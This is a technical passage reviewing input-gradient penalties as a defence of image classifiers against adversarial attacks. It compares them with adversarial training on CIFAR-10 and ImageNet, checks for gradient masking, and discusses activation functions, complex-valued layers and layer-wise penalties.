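AutoAttack appeared in 2020, after these experiments. It combines gradient attacks with different loss functions, an attack that searches for the decision boundary, and one that needs no gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it to test two 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained one with the exact plain ℓ1 penalty and the other adversarially with 3-step PGD, each for 300 epochs.

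| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.38% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Plain ℓ1 penalty | 77.74% | 46.66% | 39.60% |
| Adversarial training | 69.81% | 48.85% | 42.05% |

The penalised network's accuracy was 7.1 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the adversarially trained network's was 6.8 points lower. If the penalty had worked mainly by masking gradients, the stronger AutoAttack suite should have reduced the penalised network's accuracy by far more than the adversarially trained network's.

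The penalised network also came within 2.5 points of adversarial training and was 8 points more accurate on clean images. But the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline. Even the ordinary network reached only 89.38% on clean images, whereas Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives 93.02% for a closely related 18-layer design. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also list a training attack size of 4 for the adversarially trained network. That label may be left over from their ImageNet experiments, but if it is accurate, the network was trained against attacks half the size of those in the test.

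The exact penalty did far better here than the 19.6% it reached in Finlay and Oberman's tests, and the form of the penalty may explain part of the difference. If Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues matched its weight to the 8/255 attack, the weight on ‖g‖₁ relative to the loss was 1.5 × 8/255 ≈ 0.047, so lowering the norm by 1 always reduced the penalty by 0.047. With λ = 1, the squared penalty in its finite-difference scaling is ‖g‖₁²/3,072. Lowering the norm by 1 reduces it by about 2‖g‖₁/3,072, which is less than 0.047 whenever the norm is below 72.

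An ℓ1 norm of 72 is already too large for a robust network, because to first order an 8/255 attack would raise the loss by 72 × 8/255 ≈ 2.3, the loss of random guessing among ten classes. The plain penalty therefore pushes the norm down more strongly throughout the range relevant to robustness, and Finlay and Oberman tried no λ above 1.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran further checks for masking on a penalised network trained on ImageNet, at 4/255. They looked for several signs that usually accompany it:

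- Transferred attacks that work better than white-box ones suggest masking, because the attacker's own gradients should be the best guide. PGD examples from an adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.59% accuracy, while PGD on the network itself left it with 54%.
- A masked network may survive attacks of any size. This one's accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the attack grew.
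- Attacks on a masked network may improve a great deal with more effort. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks fooled the network on only 0.02% more of the images, and adding more attacks to the suite gained 0.08%.

Together with Finlay and Oberman's gradient-free attacks, these results make it unlikely that gradient masking accounts for much of the robustness the penalty provides at the sizes tested. They do not show how well an attack designed specifically against the penalty would work.

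### CIFAR-10 robustness in 2026

The best networks are now much more robust than any of these. Bunzel collected all 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks that RobustBench lists for ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. Their average accuracy is 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The penalised network's 39.60% is about 14 points below the AutoAttack average, but many of the listed networks are much larger or were trained on extra data.

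Bunzel also found that 96 of these networks had clean accuracy 7.6 points lower, on average, than undefended networks of the same or a similar design. Finlay and Oberman's best ℓ1-penalised network lost 4.7 points and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' network lost 11.6, so the penalty has no consistent advantage in clean accuracy either.

The highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's survey is 75.28%, compared with 73.71% for the entry that RobustBench ranks first. The network that scored 75.28% is a large adversarially trained model with 93.6% clean accuracy. Amini and colleagues added MeanSparse to it, an operation that removes small variations in the network's internal features.

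The ranking may reflect a weakness of AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 44.78% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but only 42.25% under the best known attack. That attack replaced an operation that has unhelpful gradients with a differentiable approximation, a technique Athalye and colleagues used in 2018. The MeanSparse network therefore ranks below one that scores 42.67% under AutoAttack.

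*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a similar problem with its own defence, a classifier whose reference points shift with each batch of images. Standard gradient attacks fail on it, so the paper also tests it with attacks computed on several substitute models.

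## Activation functions and larger images

Most tests of input-gradient penalties used ReLU networks and small images. In a ReLU network, the gradient at a training image can be small while the loss rises steeply a short distance away, and double backpropagation cannot directly correct this. The problem matters on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the exact penalty failed with ReLUs but, with smoother activation functions, came close to adversarial training in robustness.

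### One linear map per region

The logits are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant as long as no ReLU switches between passing on its input and outputting zero. The input space therefore divides into many flat-sided regions, and the logit gradients are constant inside each.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, write out the change at a boundary. Inside one region, and leaving out the biases, the network multiplies the input by a matrix F. If one neuron switches off and the others keep their states, the matrix becomes

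F − c bᵀ

where b is the gradient of the neuron's summed input with respect to the pixels, and c holds the rates at which the logits respond to the neuron's output. The same term appears with a plus sign when a neuron switches on. A neuron that is off at a training image contributes nothing to F there, however large its c and b are.

A classifier with two inputs and two ReLU neurons, A and B, illustrates this. Its score is

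z = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, 10x₁ − 10x₂ − 1)

and it predicts label 1 when z is positive. At x = (0.5, 0.45), neuron A is on and neuron B, with a summed input of −0.5, is off. The score is 0.95 and its gradient is (1, 1). An attacker who follows this gradient under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lowers both inputs and reaches (0.4, 0.35), where the score is still 0.75. But at (0.6, 0.35), which is also within the limit, neuron B switches on and the score is −0.55. The gradient there is (−9, 11).

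### Jumps in the penalty

Suppose training penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of the score's gradient at x = (0.5, 0.45). The penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. Raising neuron B's bias from −1 doesn't change the penalty until the bias passes −0.5, when neuron B switches on and the penalty jumps to 81 + 121 = 202.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* describes this behaviour for ReLU networks in general. For a fixed input, as long as no neuron switches on or off, the logit gradients change linearly with each weight matrix but do not depend on the biases. The penalty therefore still varies with the weights. Otherwise, its parameter gradient would be zero almost everywhere and gradient descent could not reduce it.

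Whether the penalty gives the biases a derivative depends on which function's gradient it uses. If it uses a logit's gradient, the fourth pass of double backpropagation starts from zero and, without a φ″ term, stays at zero, so no bias receives a derivative. If it uses the loss gradient, the pass starts from the slope of the softmax function, and the biases receive a derivative because they affect the prediction error.

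The paper demonstrates the jumps on a network with two hidden ReLU layers of 8 and 5 neurons, fitted to 1,500 points of a sine curve between −π and π. It fixes the input at about 1.022 and varies one weight and one bias in the second hidden layer. The slope of the output is piecewise linear in the weight and piecewise constant in the bias, with jumps in both. A penalty on the squared slope has a weight derivative that jumps where a neuron switches and a bias derivative that is zero throughout. A penalty on the loss gradient jumps at the same places, but its bias derivative is not zero.

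A training step averages the penalty over a batch. With 256 random points, the individual jumps are small and close together, and the averaged derivative is almost smooth. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* concludes that the jumps therefore do little harm in practice.

Averaging over a batch makes the updates steadier, but it does not restore the jumps that each input's derivative omits. Suppose a batch of 256 inputs all have neuron A on, and some have neuron B on. Lowering neuron B's bias switches it off for one input after another, and each switch lowers the average penalty by 200/256 ≈ 0.78. Over a large enough change in the bias, the average falls steadily. Yet double backpropagation computes a bias derivative of zero for each input, so the averaged derivative is also zero. With a penalty on the loss gradient, the computed derivative is not zero, but it still omits the jumps.

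### Smooth activation functions

GELU and SiLU are two common smooth alternatives to ReLU:

GELU(s) = s · Φ(s)

SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e^(−s))

Here Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. Like ReLU, both functions have a slope near 0 for very negative inputs and near 1 for very positive ones, but their slopes change gradually. The second derivative at s = 0 is 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, and for both functions it is nearly 0 a few units away.

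Replacing the ReLUs in the two-neuron classifier with GELUs makes the penalty at x = (0.5, 0.45) depend on neuron B. The neuron's summed input is −0.5, where its slope is now 0.13 instead of 0. The score's gradient is (−0.25, 2.40), so the penalty, which is the gradient's squared norm, is 5.8. The derivative of the penalty with respect to neuron B's bias is about 33, all of it from the φ″ term. Gradient descent therefore lowers the bias, which moves the steep region away from the training point.

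This effect has a limited range. If neuron B's weights and bias were ten times larger, its summed input would be −5. GELU is almost flat there, so the derivative would nearly vanish, just as it does with a ReLU.

The finite-difference penalty can also detect a neuron that is about to switch on, but only within its short step.

### ImageNet with ReLUs

Finlay and Oberman trained a 50-layer residual network, ResNet-50, with standard ReLUs on ImageNet, using finite differences and a squared ℓ2 penalty. They used four consumer graphics cards. As on CIFAR-10, they attacked 1,000 random images with four methods and kept the smallest successful change to each image. They report top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

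| Training | Clean error | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Mean ℓ2 distance | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.9% | 90.2% | 98.9% | 0.55 | 20.3 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 7.7% | 70.6% | 97.5% | 1.14 | 32.6 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 10.3% | 52.8% | 95.9% | 1.75 | 33.9 |

The stronger penalty cut top-5 error at 2/255 from 90.2% to 52.8% and tripled the average ℓ2 distance needed to fool the network. It made almost no difference at 8/255. Top-5 error is a lenient measure, so top-1 error must have been higher still.

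The size of the images explains part of this failure. The theory in the section on norms predicts that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is about 0.8√d times its ℓ2 norm, which is roughly 310 times for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, compared with 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. With λ = 1, the gradient of the margin between the best wrong class and the correct one had a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.27. This margin lies between −1 and 1 because the network outputs probabilities. To first order, an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 would raise it by about 310 × 0.27 × 8/255 ≈ 2.6, more than its whole range of 2. At 2/255 the estimated rise is 0.66, which would be enough to misclassify some images but not others.

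The penalty added 61% to 67% to the training time, although Finlay and Oberman give the increase as 50% in their introduction. They did not run standard multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet because it would have taken too long, so their claim that the penalty is competitive with adversarial training is based only on CIFAR-10 results.

### Gradient-norm training on a transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to ImageNet, using double backpropagation with the plain ℓ1 norm to train a Swin transformer. This network uses attention, which lets each image patch draw on information from other patches, within small windows that shift from layer to layer. Image transformers usually have smooth activation functions. The researchers started from an ordinarily trained base-size network and trained it for 100 more epochs, which took about a week on eight V100 graphics cards.

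The comparison was a network of the same design, adversarially trained on 3-step PGD attacks of size 4/255 with the best recipe then available. The robust accuracies are for AutoAttack and count only the network's first choice:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
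| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At 4/255, the usual perturbation size for ImageNet, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and had slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy was only 0.4 points at 1/255 and 1.2 points at 2/255, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that it might have been wider if they had adversarially trained networks for those sizes. Under 100-step PGD, the gap widened as the perturbation size grew but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255.

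Increasing the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4, and lowering the ordinary loss weight to match, raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

Each batch took 2.5 times as long with the penalty as in ordinary training, and 3.9 times as long with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five network passes for the penalty and eight for adversarial training, and 5/8 is almost exactly the measured time ratio of 63%. Double backpropagation can work with four passes, so their program probably ran a separate backward pass for the ordinary loss. Finlay and Oberman had measured a much larger slowdown for the exact penalty on CIFAR-10, but it did not recur here.

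FGSM adversarial training needs four passes, so it takes even less compute, but it was unreliable. With a random starting point for each attack, its accuracy under 10-step PGD was 0.8 points below the penalty's at epoch 43 and then collapsed. By epoch 57, the network classified 52% of FGSM examples correctly but only 9.78% of images under 100-step PGD. This failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, did not occur with the penalty.

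### Swapping the activation function

The Swin transformer differs from earlier penalised networks in much more than its activation function, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They took an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELUs or SiLUs. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each version briefly, for three epochs, and did the same for the ReLU network. They then trained a copy of each for 50 epochs with the penalty and another copy with 3-step adversarial training, and tested all six at 4/255:

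| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. The penalised ReLU network could not learn to classify clean images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so a step along the computed derivative may not lower the penalty. This fits the two-neuron example, where the computed derivative omits the effect of neurons switching on or off.

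The experiment is strong evidence that the activation function matters at this penalty strength. It is weaker evidence that the exact penalty cannot work with ReLUs at all, because they tried only one strength, and a weaker penalty might have left the network trainable. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy close to that of adversarial training. Its architecture normally uses ReLUs, and they do not mention replacing them.

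The optimiser mattered too. The gradient norm changes drastically early in training, and even smooth networks collapsed when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a high starting learning rate or an optimiser that does not adapt its step size for each parameter. They instead used a variant of Adam, which does, and gradually increased the penalty weight over the first five epochs. They suggest that earlier groups may have failed partly because of their choice of optimiser.

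### Where adversarial training is still ahead

The two robust Swin networks have almost the same gradient norm and relative curvature on unaltered validation images. The mean ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. The mean curvature relative to the gradient was 2.15 for the penalised network and 2.17 for the adversarially trained one, compared with about 10,000 for the ordinarily trained one.

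Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the loss of the penalised and adversarially trained networks along a straight line from each image to its 5-step PGD example. Close to the image, the penalised network had the lower loss. Further out, its gradient and curvature grew faster, and its loss rose above that of the adversarially trained network. This supports a mild form of the old objection that the penalty constrains the network only very near the training points.

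Applying the penalty at other points helped a little. Further training with the penalty on images with random noise raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. One epoch of training with the penalty on PGD examples raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 56.12% to 56.49%.

A direct penalty on curvature might narrow the gap, but it would remove most of the saving in time. According to Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, training with such penalties takes about four times as long as ordinary training. The ratio for 3-step adversarial training on the Swin transformer was the same. They study the stability of explanations rather than predictions, and argue that a larger learning rate lowers the curvature with respect to the input while adding almost no training time.

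### Gradients that follow edges

The input gradients of both robust Swin networks resembled the images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the edge strength at each pixel with the logarithm of the gradient's size. The correlation was about +0.57 for both robust networks and −0.44 for the ordinary network, which was most sensitive in the flat parts of the image.

To test whether this pattern causes robustness or only accompanies it, they trained a network to align its logit gradients with the image edges, without penalising the size of the gradients. The network reached 35.02% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of what adversarial training achieves, and 76.80% clean accuracy. Noack and colleagues had found on MNIST that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size, and this result extends their finding to large photographs.

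The results again depended heavily on the choice of gradient. Training to align the loss gradient with the edges made no progress in 27 epochs. Aligning only the absolute values of a logit's gradient produced maps that looked right, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust.

### Complex-valued layers

Yeats, Chen and Li (2021), in *Improving Gradient Regularization using Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, changed the network's arithmetic, not just its activation function. A complex number has a size and an angle, called its phase. Multiplying by a complex weight changes both, so the contributions to a neuron's sum can reinforce or cancel each other depending on their phases.

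In their design, the slope of each activation depends on the combination of inputs to the layer, so the network can learn a response that is locally stable around the training examples. They also argue that the derivatives with respect to the complex weights make the penalty conflict less with the ordinary loss, which reduces the loss of accuracy. Their penalised complex-valued networks outperformed real-valued ones with similar size and computing requirements, and their robustness approached that of real-valued networks with multi-step adversarial training.

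*Imaginary Numbers Protect AI From Very Real Threats* (Duke University's Pratt School of Engineering, 2021) reports that the method needs only two complex-valued layers. It describes tests on house numbers and clothing, which are much easier to classify than ImageNet photographs. Yeats told the school that the problem was still "open and challenging".

*Perturbing the Phase* (2026) also cites earlier work in which gradient regularization was more effective in complex-valued networks than in real-valued ones. To its authors' knowledge, nobody had compared the robustness of the two kinds of network on complex-valued inputs, although processing such inputs is a main use of complex-valued networks.

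### Penalties inside the network

*DREG* (2026) penalizes the derivatives of individual layers instead of the input gradient. A program can compute these derivatives during the forward pass. *DREG* argues that a network can have a moderate input gradient even when some layers strongly amplify their inputs, because other layers offset the amplification. Its penalty consistently outperformed an input-gradient penalty in its experiments. However, the argument concerns stability in general. An attacker can change only the input, so to first order the damage depends only on the overall gradient.

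Johnson and Rim avoid input gradients. In a forward pass, their method computes the difference between each hidden layer's summed inputs and its ReLU outputs, and passes it through the remaining layers without the ReLUs. Training penalises the network if adding a multiple of the resulting vector to the logits would change its prediction.

On MNIST, this took less time than 3-step adversarial training. It was as robust as 3-step training for ℓ2 changes of up to 2% of the image's ℓ2 norm, and as robust as 40-step training up to 1.2%. For larger changes, adversarial training was better. Johnson and Rim attribute this to relying on a local description, which no longer holds once an attack moves the input into another linear region. They tested only MNIST and do not claim that the method works on larger images.
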